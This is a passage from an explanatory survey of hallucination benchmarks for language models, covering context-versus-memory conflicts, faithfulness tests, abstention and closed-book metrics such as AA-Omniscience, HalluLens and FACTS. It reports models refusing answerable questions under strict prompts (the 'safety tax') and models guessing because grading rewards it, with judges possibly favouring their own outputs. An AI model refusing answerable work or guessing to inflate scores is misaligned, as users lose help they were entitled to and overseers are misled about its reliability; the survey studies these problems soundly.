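These models are old, but their results show that document order can affect accuracy. GPT-4o was 13.4 points more accurate with the correct document first, although both prompts contained the same two documents. The correct answer is "no" in 73.5% of the cases, so a baseline that always answered "no" would beat Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in all four columns with documents. The yes-or-no format also prevents a model from replying that the documents disagree, which is the reply that earns credit in FaithEval.

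### When the text contradicts what the model remembers

In the counterfactual part of FaithEval, the text contains a claim that conflicts with common knowledge, and the model is marked correct for repeating it. This applies the altered-fact step of the diagnostic procedure to a whole benchmark. Researchers ran such experiments before today's chatbots existed, and for several years the results seemed to contradict each other.

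In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021), Longpre and colleagues took questions whose answer was a person, date, number, organisation or place. They replaced the answer everywhere in the passage with a different one, leaving the rest unchanged. They concluded that models rely too much on what they have memorised. Across seven models, the output was the remembered answer about 47% of the time, according to Jeripity Venkata (2026) in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*.

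Xie and colleagues found nearly the opposite in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (2023). They asked the model a question and recorded its answer, for example that Demis Hassabis is the chief scientist of DeepMind. Then they changed the name to Jeff Dean and had ChatGPT write a text with made-up evidence for the new claim. Models that saw only this text followed it about 96% of the time, by Jeripity Venkata's account. In the experiments by Longpre and colleagues, models followed the text at most 53% of the time.

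Jeripity Venkata attributes the gap to the quality of the texts. A passage with a swapped name still contains many details that fit the original person, so a model can detect the mismatch, whereas a text written from scratch around the false claim has no such details. The effect of fluent passages in *Memory vs. Context?* fits this explanation. But Jeripity Venkata didn't compare the two kinds of text, and his experiments show that a model can follow a claim without a coherent account to support it. He put one sentence in front of each question, such as "The director of Supercock is David Nutter", and four of his five models followed it at least 96% of the time.

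The models had also changed between the two studies. In *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022), Chen and colleagues gave models many retrieved passages and altered the answer in all of them. The models still gave the original answer in 2–15% of cases, mostly on questions whose answers had also appeared in the fine-tuning data, the question-and-answer examples used to train the models for the task. Chen and colleagues inferred that this happened almost entirely because of fine-tuning, and they note that the 2021 study had found a similar pattern. If they are right, some of the 47% came from models that had been trained on the same answers the experimenters then removed. ChatGPT-era models answer such questions without that training. Text quality and training probably both contributed, and separating their effects would require testing both kinds of text on the same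 models.

*Three Regimes* does separate some other influences. Jeripity Venkata took 450 questions from PopQA, a set of questions about people and works of varying fame, and divided them into three equal groups by the monthly Wikipedia page views of the subject. Each model first answered without a document. It then saw a sentence with a false answer, either alone or after its own earlier answer, with the remark that a new source disagreed. For 100 of the questions, he also told the models to use their own knowledge and warned them that the document might contain errors. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer:

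| Model | Document alone | After its own answer | Told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |

Once a model had given its own answer, it was less likely to follow the document if the subject was more famous. Each added unit of log-popularity cut the odds of following the document by 31–40%, depending on the model. With natural logarithms, a unit is an increase in page views by a factor of about 2.7. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so they can fall much faster than percentages. Claude followed the document for 95.3% of the least viewed subjects and 71.7% of the most viewed, so its odds fell from about 20:1 to 2.5:1.

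The figure of 31–40% doesn't apply to the ordinary case in which a user supplies a document and asks a question. In that case, four of the five models followed the document almost regardless of how famous the subject was. The figure may also reflect whether the model knew the fact more than how firmly the fact was stored. Models answer more questions correctly about famous subjects, and a model is likely to abandon an answer more readily if it was a guess. Jeripity Venkata lists correctness among the influences he didn't control for. In a variant where the prompt merely reminded Llama of its earlier answer, Llama accepted the false document for 83.0% of the questions it had got wrong and 56.6% of those it had got right.

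Single invented sentences are also a poor substitute for real documents. In HealthContradict, the prompt told the models to answer from the document, but when GPT-4o was given only the incorrect document, it contradicted it in 64.5% of cases. The benchmark counts these answers as correct because it measures truth, which is also what a patient would want. By the standard of faithfulness they are reading errors, and in most of them the model's memory probably overrode the document. Others may have occurred because a rambling web page states its conclusion less plainly than one invented sentence does. When comparing "robustness" on one benchmark with "faithfulness" on another, it helps to check whether the answers that raise the first score could lower the second.

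*Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues, September 2026) found that models were almost as faithful to false facts as to true ones. Nine open models turned small sets of facts into sentences. Each fact consisted of a subject, a relation and an object, and most came from Czech and Slovak local knowledge. The sets came in a true version, a false version with real names and dates in the wrong places, and a version with invented names and dates. On the 912 sets with all three versions, the judge model Kimi K3 scored the outputs for faithfulness from 1 to 5. The average was 4.49 for true facts, 4.46 for invented ones and 4.44 for false ones.

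This does not prove that memory is harmless. The models often failed to identify the false facts as false. When asked to sort the inputs into true, false and invented, the best model was right 54.2% of the time, against 33% for guessing. An average can also hide rare but serious errors, since a penalty of 0.049 would result if the scores of 1.2% of outputs fell from 5 to 1. Llama 4 Scout, for instance, wrote that the Battle of White Mountain took place in 1620, the true year, when the input gave 2013. Still, when Kochelka and colleagues grouped the outputs by how each model judged the input, large models scored 4.94 on facts they judged true and 4.92 on facts they judged false.

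The choice of judge affected the results more than the falsehood of the input did. When DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview judged the same outputs, the penalty for false input was 0.177, more than three times the penalty under Kimi K3. Human annotators agreed much less with DeepSeek's scores than with Kimi K3's. But Kimi K3 also scored outputs higher than the annotators did, by 0.35 points when the facts were true and 0.16 when they were false. That 0.19-point difference is about four times the penalty measured with Kimi K3, so the tested models may have done no worse on false input.

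Zhang and colleagues report a far larger effect from their paired passages, some of which have both an original and a counterfactual version. They told every model to answer only from the passage. Without step-by-step reasoning, Qwen3.6-27B answered 88.4% of the questions correctly from the original passages and 47.4% from the counterfactual ones. Its abstentions rose only from 6.6% to 12.9%, so most of the lost correct answers became wrong ones. Memory may not explain the whole drop. None of the 39 models got above 54.3% on the counterfactual passages, and the small Qwen3-0.6B, with reasoning, reached 48.4%, well above the 34.5% of Llama-3.3-70B. These low scores across model sizes could mean that some altered passages are confusing or that their answer key is unreliable, but they could also mean that larger models have more knowledge that interferes.

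*When Less is More* (2026) gives evidence that size can hurt. The experiment concerns context compression, in which one model turns a text into a short series of number lists and a second model tries to reconstruct the text from them. The experimenters trained compressors from 0.6 to 90 billion parameters, always with the same decoder in the main tests, and fed them texts with counterfactual claims. Questions about the altered facts then showed whether the claims had survived. At 16-fold compression, these were the results for the Llama family:

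| Compressor | Overlap with the original wording (0–1) | Altered facts preserved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 0.82 | 78% |
| 3 billion | 0.81 | 82% |
| 11 billion | 0.85 | 70% |
| 90 billion | 0.86 | 65% |

The largest compressor reproduced the wording best but was the least accurate on the altered facts. It can get nearly every word right and still change a white strawberry to a red one, which barely affects a measure of word overlap. Larger compressors also more often reversed who did what to whom, an error unrelated to stored facts. The Qwen family showed the same decline, from 83% at 4 billion parameters to 67% at 32 billion.

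The disadvantage of larger compressors doesn't carry over to ordinary prompting. In the Czech and Slovak study, larger models were generally more faithful, and Nie and colleagues found the same for reasoning models. A prompted model can go back to the original words at every step, while the decoder in the compression experiment has only what the compressor kept. Large models probably read better but also have more knowledge to substitute for a lost detail, so the disadvantage shows up mainly when the original is no longer available. The compressors were also all trained the same way, which may have suited the medium-sized ones best.

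### Reading ability or obedience

Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) argue in *HALLUHARD* that tests of faithfulness to a text depend heavily on whether the model obeys the instruction to use only that text, and so may not measure its tendency to hallucinate. They make this argument while reviewing earlier work and don't test it, but other experiments do.

*Three Regimes* supports them. When told to use only the document, all five models gave its false answer essentially every time. When told to use their own knowledge with the same document, they gave that answer less often, with drops ranging from 29 points for DeepSeek V3 to 94 points for GPT-5.5. This was the largest effect in the study. The models that followed the document most reliably by default were also the best at disregarding it when told to, which suggests that the scores don't measure a fixed tendency to trust documents.

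Lai and Huang (2026), in *FutureBench*, show that a prompt asking a model to check a passage can make it more likely to adopt a false answer from that passage. They wrote three passages for each of 3,629 questions about news events: one with the true answer, one with a false answer and one with neither. The first prompt allowed the model to use both the passage and its own knowledge, and to give the answer it believed. The second told it to check whether the passage was sufficient and trustworthy, and then to answer from the passage or abstain. For events before the models' knowledge cutoff, the second prompt raised the share of false answers taken from the passage in all five models, from 33.9% to 87.0% for o4-mini.

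The checking prompt also makes the passage the model's main source. Lai and Huang separated the two instructions using 902 questions about later events. In all five models, the prompt that gave the passage priority without asking for checking produced the most false answers, 97.3% for o4-mini. The request to check reduced the number, but only to 95.6% for o4-mini. The prompts also differ in other wording, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of checking. But a false passage can still look sufficient and consistent, and a model that checks only for those qualities will accept it.

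Lai and Huang also tested a prompt that warned of misleading passages and put the model's own knowledge first. It restored the correct answer in 546 of the 552 cases in which GPT-5.1 had dropped it for the false one. GPT-5.1 had therefore been following the earlier prompt's rule about which source should take priority, and had not lost the fact or failed to understand the question.

Fan and colleagues are therefore right about tests in which the text competes with memory. A score from such a test depends on both the model and the prompt, so testers should report it for at least two instructions, with the passages unchanged. If the score changes with the instruction, better wording may fix the errors. If it doesn't, the errors have another cause. Kochelka and colleagues tried this by telling their models to treat every input as authoritative and not to correct it. The average score changed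 by 0.012 points, and 88% of the outputs kept the same score, so failure to follow instructions explains few of the remaining errors in that task.

The objection is much weaker when the model remembers nothing that competes with the text. No model can have learned the invented facts in the Balzac test or the position of a door in HalluWorld, so a wrong answer there doesn't come from preferring a remembered fact. Instructions still matter in these tests when the answer is missing from the text, because the model has to know whether the tester wants it to give its best guess or abstain.

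### Models that refuse to answer

A faithfulness score usually counts unsupported statements, and a refusal contains none. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili point out that a model that refused every question would get a perfect score. They ran their Balzac test with an ordinary prompt and with a strict one, which told the model to reply that something wasn't mentioned if the story neither stated nor implied it, and added "Don't make it up." These are the results at each model's maximum text length, with the ordinary prompt first:

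| Model | Facts found | Correct inferences | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 99% → 97% | 98% → 99% | 86% → 86% |
| ChatGPT-5-mini | 89% → 72% | 88% → 68% | 73% → 90% |
| Claude-4.5-haiku | 68% → 67% | 48% → 48% | 78% → 77% |
| Deepseek-v3.2-chat | 99% → 97% | 92% → 94% | 84% → 87% |

The strict prompt raised ChatGPT-5-mini's faithfulness score by 17 points. But the share of facts in the text that it missed also rose by 17 points, because it refused many questions that it could have answered. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili call this loss a "safety tax". The loss was large for only one of their four models, and the strict prompt hardly changed the results for Claude-4.5-haiku and Gemini-2.5-flash.

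Abstaining more often can look like resistance to false information. In FutureBench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's share of false answers taken from passages about recent events fell from 71.6% to 60.9% with the checking prompt. Of the 247 false answers that disappeared, 243 became abstentions and only four became correct answers. The prompt also lowered the model's accuracy with true passages from 71.6% to 56.0%, which a test with only false passages would have missed.

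A test can mislead even if it includes some answerable questions, as a training experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on answerable questions that required several facts and unanswerable questions that required only one. The trained model abstained on 98.6% of the unanswerable one-fact questions, which would look excellent on a benchmark. But it also abstained on 61.7% of the answerable one-fact questions, and it answered 63.4% of the unanswerable questions that required several facts. It had apparently learned to recognise the type of question instead of checking the passage. When they trained the model on matched pairs of answerable and unanswerable questions, it abstained on 86.4% of the unanswerable one-fact questions and only 7.7% of the answerable ones.

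A test needs answerable and unanswerable versions of the same question, as in the paired benchmark by Zhang and colleagues. Open-ended tasks such as summaries often have no matching unanswerable version. FACTS Grounding, a leaderboard for long answers about supplied documents, instead disqualifies replies that don't fulfil the user's request. This catches plain refusals, but a summary that leaves out everything difficult is harder to catch because someone must first decide what it should have contained.

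## Testing what a model knows without a text

A closed-book test gives the model no document, so a wrong answer can't come from misreading one. The tester asks questions with short, fixed answers, such as names, dates and numbers, and the model has no search engine or other tools. A second model usually compares each reply with a reference answer, because a simple program would treat "3 May" and "May 3rd" as different. The second model then marks the reply as correct, wrong or an abstention.

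Such tests are still useful now that many models can search the web. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) point out in *AA-Omniscience* that a model has to understand the acronyms in a question before it can search well, and that a model with more knowledge needs fewer slow and costly searches.

An influential early test of this kind is SimpleQA, which OpenAI published in 2024. It asks short questions whose answers are indisputable and shouldn't change over time. Fan and colleagues report that GPT-4o Search Preview scored 90% on it and GPT-5-thinking with web search scored 95.1%. About 3% of the benchmark is thought to contain errors, so scores can hardly go higher. But both models could look up the answers, so their scores are weak evidence of stored knowledge. Two SimpleQA scores are comparable as measures of stored knowledge only if both models worked closed-book.

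### AA-Omniscience and its "hallucination rate"

Jackson and colleagues built a harder test, AA-Omniscience, at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The first version, from November 2025, had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. An automated system wrote questions from facts in authoritative publications, then revised or discarded the flawed questions. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many correct answers, so the system narrowed it to ask for a Privy Council case decided in 2020. It dropped a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified because it tested memory of one page rather than knowledge of the subject.

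The system also tested the questions on models from many laboratories to make sure the questions were difficult. A model that gets half of them wrong may therefore do much better on the questions people ordinarily ask.

Each model receives an instruction to answer only if it is confident, and a grading model sorts the replies into four groups. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The answer 24.8 is correct, 25 is partially correct and 28.0 is wrong, while a reply that the model isn't certain counts as not attempted. If *c*, *p*, *w* and *a* are the numbers of correct, partially correct, wrong and unattempted answers, the three main measures are:

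- Accuracy = *c* / (*c* + *p* + *w* + *a*)
- Hallucination rate = *w* / (*p* + *w* + *a*)
- Net score = 100 × (*c* − *w*) / (*c* + *p* + *w* + *a*)

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the page for the current version, defines the hallucination rate the same way, as the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not answer correctly. This rate is easy to mistake for the share of a model's answers that are false, which can be far lower.

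An invented test with 100 questions shows how a model can know more, make fewer false statements and still have the higher rate:

| Invented data | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80 | 50 |
| Wrong | 12 | 20 |
| Abstained | 8 | 30 |
| Hallucination rate | 12/20 = 60% | 20/50 = 40% |
| Share of attempted answers that are wrong | 12/92 = 13% | 20/70 = 29% |
| Net score | 68 | 30 |

Model A fails only 20 questions, so its 12 wrong answers give it a hallucination rate of 60%. The rate can rise even when a model only improves. Suppose Model B learns 20 of the facts it used to abstain on, and nothing else changes. It still gives 20 wrong answers, but now out of 30 failures instead of 50, so its hallucination rate rises from 40% to 67%.

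A higher hallucination rate isn't always such an artefact. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has an accuracy of 58%, ten points above the earlier Gemini 4 Argon, and a hallucination rate of 11%, against Argon's 4%. Out of every 100 questions, Argon failed to answer 52 correctly and gave wrong answers to about 2 of those. If Carbon had given the same number of wrong answers among its 42 failures, its rate would be 5%. Its actual rate of 11% means nearly 5 wrong answers per 100 questions, so most of the increase came from additional wrong answers.

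Here are the latest results for four models, two of them from Anthropic. The formulas above yield the figures marked "about", with some error from rounding:

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong per 100 questions | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | about 57% | about 12 | 67 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 11% | about 5 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | about 65% | 50% | about 17 | 48 |
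| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | 4% | about 2 | 46 |

Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy and net score of any model on the test, but also the highest hallucination rate of these four. Per 100 questions, it gives 21 more correct answers than Carbon and about 7 more wrong ones, so Carbon is the better choice if a wrong answer does more than roughly three times as much harm as a correct one does good.

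A low rate alone is weak evidence of reliability. Artificial Analysis' older page, *AA-Omniscience*, reports that the lowest rate on the first version of the test, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model. This means it gave a wrong answer to only 1% of the questions it did not answer correctly, and abstained or answered partially on the rest. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* says the test is part of the company's overall index of model quality, where accuracy counts for 10% and the absence of hallucinations for 5%. A model that refused every question would have a rate of zero and receive the full 5%.

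The current version, 1.1, has 3,000 questions, all private. Artificial Analysis (2026) removed the public questions and those that had become too easy, revised faulty ones and added new ones. Most models score lower as a result, so scores from versions 1 and 1.1 aren't comparable. Leaked answers don't seem to have been a problem before the change, since average scores on public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points across 86 models.

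### Three tasks from HalluLens

In HalluLens, Bang and colleagues define hallucination in terms of what was in the training data. They generate new questions for each evaluation so that developers can't train a model on them in advance. Two of the three tasks draw on Wikipedia, which nearly all developers presumably include in their training data, and the third uses questions about things that don't exist.

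For the short-answer task, a model writes 5,000 questions from Wikipedia articles, such as who played flute on "Living in the Material World". Bang and colleagues sort the articles into ten levels by how central each is in Wikipedia's network of links, and take 500 from each level. They use centrality as a rough measure of how often the content occurs in training data. In a sample they checked, 97.2% of the reference answers were correct.

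They call every abstention on these questions a "false refusal", on the grounds that the model should have the answer. This is too strict, since a model doesn't retain everything in its training data and should abstain when it hasn't retained the answer.

For the invented items, Bang and colleagues make names in two ways. They recombine words from the names of real species and medicines, which gives 8,000 questions about things like the animal *Penapis lusitanica*. They also have language models think up businesses, events and products, such as a Hong Kong bookstore called Storyhouse, and run a web search to confirm that none exists. A model fails if its reply treats the thing as real. The table gives results for six of the 13 models:

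| Model | Abstained on real facts | Wrong when it answered | Correct overall | Accepted recombined names | Accepted invented businesses, events and products |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.1% | 45.2% | 52.6% | 65.9% | 18.7% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 56.8% | 26.8% | 31.6% | 11.5% | 2.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 52.0% | 37.3% | 30.1% | 40.7% | 7.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 20.0% | 50.2% | 39.8% | 66.9% | 14.8% |
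| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.1% | 48.4% | 8.7% | 19.8% | 6.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.9% | 85.2% | 12.7% | 64.5% | 34.2% |

All of these models date from 2024, so the ranking is out of date, but comparing the columns is still useful. Llama-3.1-8B accepted few invented items, but it also abstained on 83.1% of the questions about real facts, so its low acceptance rate probably reflects a general tendency to abstain rather than good judgment.

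Bang and colleagues also use the term "hallucination rate", but they divide the number of wrong answers by the number of questions the model attempted. By this measure, GPT-4o did far better than Qwen2.5-7B, with 45.2% against 85.2%. The formula from Artificial Analysis reverses the ranking on the same answers, with about 91% for GPT-4o and about 84% for Qwen2.5-7B, because GPT-4o hardly ever abstained.

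The task with long answers has 250 prompts, for example to describe the effects of Cyclone Bejisa on the island of Réunion. A model splits each answer into atomic claims and compares every claim with passages from Wikipedia. Bang and colleagues deliberately leave out the rest of the web, because they want to test agreement with the training data and not truth. They calculate two figures for each answer and then combine them:

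- Precision *P* is the share of claims that Wikipedia supports.
- Recall *R* is the number of supported claims divided by 32, up to a maximum of 1.
- The combined score, F1, is 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

Recall prevents a model from getting a high score with one safe sentence, but it also rewards length. Suppose one answer makes 20 claims, of which 18 have support, and another makes 40, of which 28 do. The first has a precision of 90% and an F1 of 69%. The second has 12 unsupported claims instead of 2 and a precision of 70%, but its F1 is higher, at 78%. Claude-3-haiku and Claude-3-sonnet had the same F1, 58.5%, although haiku's precision was 65.2% and sonnet's was 57.0%, so someone worried about false statements should look at precision first.

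### Invented items and obscure ones

Alongside HalluHard, their benchmark of long answers with citations, Fan and colleagues ran a small experiment on when models abstain. They wrote 350 short questions, 50 in each of seven groups. Three groups covered extremely obscure or made-up facts in geography, history and science. The other four covered artworks and research papers, half invented and half real but little known, such as works by minor artists in local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations. The invented and real items went into identical question templates, so wording couldn't explain a difference in how models responded to them.

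The models tended to abstain on the invented artworks and papers and to guess on the obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that obscure real titles, unlike invented ones, have often left a consistent trace in the training data. The trace isn't enough for a correct answer, but it makes the item look familiar, and a guess has some chance of being right. This is a hypothesis, since they didn't check what the training data contained. Small differences between models mean little, because each group had only 50 questions.

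The HalluLens results fit the idea of traces fairly well. All 13 models accepted recombined species and medicine names, which are made of real words, more often than invented businesses, events and products. The paper's discussion has this the wrong way round, but its table of results is clear. A model can also use such a name to make up an answer. Asked about the non-existent plant *Koponeniella brandegeei*, a Claude model replied that it belonged to the genus *Koponeniella*, which anyone could infer from the name, and added that it was native to Mexico.

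Another result from HalluLens is harder to use because it contradicts the paper's own argument. Bang and colleagues set their invented businesses and events in places that books mention rarely, fairly often or very often. They argue that models are most likely to fabricate about the middle group, because models know something about those places but not enough. Yet they report that models accepted the fewest inventions there.

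A test made only of invented items can therefore overrate a model that abstains on them but still guesses about obscure real things. Those guesses are probably the greater danger in practice, because most users ask about things that exist. Step-by-step reasoning doesn't reliably help. In the experiment by Fan and colleagues, GPT-5.2 abstained much more often with it, especially on obscure items, but the DeepSeek models tended to abstain less.

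### Never learned, learned wrongly or not recalled

A wrong closed-book answer can have three causes, and each calls for a different remedy:

| Cause | Evidence for it | What can help |
|---|---|---|
| The model never learned the fact | No wording of the question brings out the correct answer | A supplied text, or abstention |
| The model learned something false | It gives the same false answer under many wordings, and the training data contain that answer | A correct text, if the model follows it |
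| The model stored the fact but didn't recall it | Some wording brings out the correct answer more often than chance would | A better question, or more reasoning |

Invented items are the clearest case of something a model can't have learned about. Among real facts, those a model is most likely to have missed appear in its training data once or not at all, or concern events after training ended. Fewer than 2% of the questions in the first version of AA-Omniscience concerned facts that first became public in 2025, so it tested little knowledge of recent events. Fine-tuning a model on new facts to fill such gaps can encourage it to hallucinate, according to a study cited by Bang and colleagues.

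A model that has learned a common misconception may repeat it confidently. TruthfulQA, an older and widely used test, is designed to measure such errors. Bang and colleagues advise against using it to test for hallucination, because their definition excludes falsehoods from the training data. They also found that some of its reference answers are wrong and that developers' training data now include the test, so a high score today may only show that a model has seen the answers.

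Failed recall is the hardest cause to establish. The short Wikipedia questions in HalluLens are meant to isolate it, because the facts were presumably in the training data. But a model can fail to learn a fact that was in its training data. HALoGEN's finding about the colleges of US senators has the same limitation. In HalluLens, GPT-4o and Claude-3-sonnet made more errors on obscure articles than on central ones, which poor learning would explain at least as well as failed recall.

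Rephrasing the question or asking it repeatedly may bring out a stored fact, but a correct answer is weaker evidence when fewer answers are possible. On a yes-or-no question, two different guesses are certain to include the right one. Ten different guesses at a birthday have about a 3% chance of including the right date, so a correct date among ten attempts is good evidence that the model stored it. A tester who asks for 100 people's birthdays this way should still expect to get about three of them right by luck.

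### Does the grading make models guess?

Kalai and colleagues blame much of the guessing on the usual way of grading, which gives a point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. Any guess with some chance of being right therefore scores better on average than not answering. Over 100 questions where each guess has a 10% chance of being right, a model that guesses gains about 10 points and makes about 90 false statements. Developers who choose among versions of a model by test score will tend to keep the version that guesses.

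If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses *k* points, a guess with probability *q* of being right earns *q* − *k*(1 − *q*) on average, which is positive only if *q* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). Answering is therefore worthwhile above 50% confidence with a penalty of 1, above 75% with a penalty of 3 and above 90% with a penalty of 9. The net score in AA-Omniscience uses a penalty of 1, so a model that is 60% sure should answer, and about four in ten of those answers will be false.

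The usual right-or-wrong grading can reward guessing, as a comparison of two Llama models of the same size shows. Llama-3.3-70B abstained on far fewer HalluLens questions than Llama-3.1-70B, and its share of correct answers was almost 10 points higher, so it would clearly win under that grading. But its wrong answers made up about 40% of all questions, against 18% for the older model. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, Llama-3.1-70B scores about 12 and Llama-3.3-70B about zero. The comparison doesn't show why the newer model guesses more, since Meta may have had reasons other than grading for training it to refuse less.

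The same data are evidence against a strong version of the argument. The Llama-3.1 models abstained on 52% to 83% of the questions, even though the industry was already judging models mostly by right-or-wrong tests, so developers evidently have some freedom despite the incentive. Current results on AA-Omniscience also suggest this, since Gemini 4 Argon has a hallucination rate of 4% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has one of 50%.

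Changing the rules for a finished model isn't enough either. AA-Omniscience includes an explicit instruction to abstain when unsure, yet GPT-5 with high reasoning effort had a hallucination rate of 81% when the test came out. A model also needs a reasonably accurate estimate of its own chance of being right, which no scoring rule provides. Kalai and colleagues could reply that training had already taught GPT-5 to guess. Settling this would require training two copies of a model that differ only in how the tests used in training treat abstention.

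Penalties for wrong answers can make a model look good for declining to answer. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that abstained on every question would get a net score of 0, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models they first tested. Even the most cautious of those models attempted 42% of the questions. The best net score is now 67, and abstaining on everything would no longer earn a high rank.

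The right penalty also depends on the task. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test, it argued that models should never make up factual information, but that in other work, such as coding a new feature, an attempt that might fail can be useful. A programmer can run the code to see whether it works. Someone who asks for the dose of a medicine usually can't check the answer so easily, and a penalty of 1 would still reward an answer that is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong.

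## The same models scored on both tasks

Faithfulness tests and closed-book tests usually differ in their models, judges and dates, which makes it hard to tell whether a model that reads well also knows a lot. The FACTS Leaderboard gives the same models both kinds of test. Google DeepMind (2025) announced it in December 2025 with results for 15 models, and Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, describe its four parts:

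- **Grounding:** long answers about a supplied document
- **Parametric:** short closed-book questions
- **Search:** questions that the model answers with a search engine
- **Multimodal:** questions about a picture

The overall FACTS Score is the average of the four.

### How FACTS builds and judges its tests

People wrote the grounding prompts. Each contains a document of up to 32,000 tokens from a field such as finance, medicine or law, a request for something like a summary or an explanation, and an instruction to use only the document. The writers avoided requests that needed calculation or expert knowledge, so faulty arithmetic should affect this score less than HalluWorld's.

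Two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, judge each answer. An answer counts as accurate only if the prompt supports every claim that needs support. The judges also disqualify answers that evade the request, such as a summary of the pros and cons of wind energy that mentions only "some challenges". The final score is the average of the two judges' scores.

The closed-book part has 2,104 questions based on what many users ask, for example who played harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files*. Cheng and colleagues selected them in four steps:

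1. A model picked out questions with a single short answer that doesn't change over time.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered them with web search, and only questions whose answers had support in Wikipedia stayed in.
3. Five open-weight models, which anyone can download, tried the questions without search. Any question that one of them answered correctly was dropped.
4. Three people checked each remaining question and answer.

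Gemini 2.5 Pro then grades every reply three times against the reference answer. The main score is the share of correct replies, so an abstention counts the same as a wrong answer.

### Two scores that come apart

The table shows seven of the 15 models. The last column is 100% minus the percentages of correct answers and abstentions, so it includes the few replies that the grader couldn't classify.

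| Model | Grounding | Closed-book: correct | Closed-book: abstained | Closed-book: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 63.2% | 1.9% | about 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% | 30.7% | 5.1% | about 64% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 55.8% | 13.3% | about 31% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 76.4% | 1.4% | about 22% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1% | 30.6% | 14.0% | about 55% |
| GPT-5 mini | 58.3% | 16.0% | 67.6% | about 16% |
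| o3 | 36.2% | 57.1% | 1.9% | about 41% |

OpenAI's o3 and Claude 4.5 Opus have almost the same FACTS Score, 52.0 and 51.3, but o3 did far better on closed-book questions and Opus did far better when given a document. Someone choosing a model to summarise contracts would learn little from the overall score.

A rank correlation measures how similar two rankings are. It is 1 if they are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The squared differences between each model's grounding rank and its closed-book rank add up to 402 across all 15 models, which gives a correlation of 1 − 6 × 402 / (15 × 224), or 0.28.

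This correlation is very uncertain. If the 15 models were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly −0.3 to 0.7. Several of the models are also closely related and come from the same developer. Leaving out o3 alone raises the correlation to 0.41. The table is good evidence that a model can rank high on one test and low on the other, but it gives little indication of how often that happens.

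The same calculation for grounding and search gives a correlation of only 0.04, although both tests require a model to read supplied text. A general reading ability should have produced a stronger correlation, so much of the variation in the grounding score may be specific to that test. If it is, the scores are weak evidence that reading and recall are separate abilities.

The change from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro is similarly hard to interpret. The closed-book score rose by 13.2 points, while the grounding score fell by 5.2. Each score has a margin of error of about two points, so the fall is unlikely to be due to chance. The newer model may have more knowledge that interferes with its reading of the documents, as the large compressors in the compression experiment seemed to. But if this were the main influence on grounding scores, models that know more would tend to have lower grounding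 scores, whereas the overall correlation is slightly positive. The documents also contained no altered facts, so the scores cannot show whether an unsupported claim came from memory.

### Other explanations for the gap

Abstention explains some individual scores. GPT-5 mini's closed-book score of 16.0% is nearly the lowest, but it made fewer false statements than any other model, including Gemini 3 Pro, which scored highest. This is because GPT-5 mini declined to answer two questions out of three. When it answered, it was right about half the time. Claude 4.5 Opus abstained on only 14.0% of the questions, so its low score mostly reflects wrong answers. Ranking all 15 models by the share of attempted questions they got right, instead of by the share of all questions, raises the correlation with grounding only from 0.28 to 0.34.

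The grounding judges are a bigger concern. Cheng and colleagues compared them with human ratings of 320 answers, of which people had accepted 252 and rejected 68. Their published precision and recall figures yield these counts:

| Judge | Unfaithful answers caught | Faithful answers wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33 of 68 (49%) | 42 of 252 (17%) |
| GPT-5 | 46 of 68 (68%) | 69 of 252 (27%) |

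Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with the human ratings 76% of the time and GPT-5 72%. A judge that accepted every answer would have agreed 79% of the time. At these error rates, a model that raised its share of faithful answers by 10 points would gain only about 3.6 points on the leaderboard. A difference in style that makes the judges slightly more likely to reject answers could easily have a larger effect.

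The two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, may also overrate their own answers and those of related models. They rank second and third on grounding, just behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. Cheng and colleagues use two judges because models tend to rate their own output too highly, but they average the scores, so each judge still contributes half of its own score. The ranking may still be correct, and grading the same answers with a judge from a third developer would help to test it.

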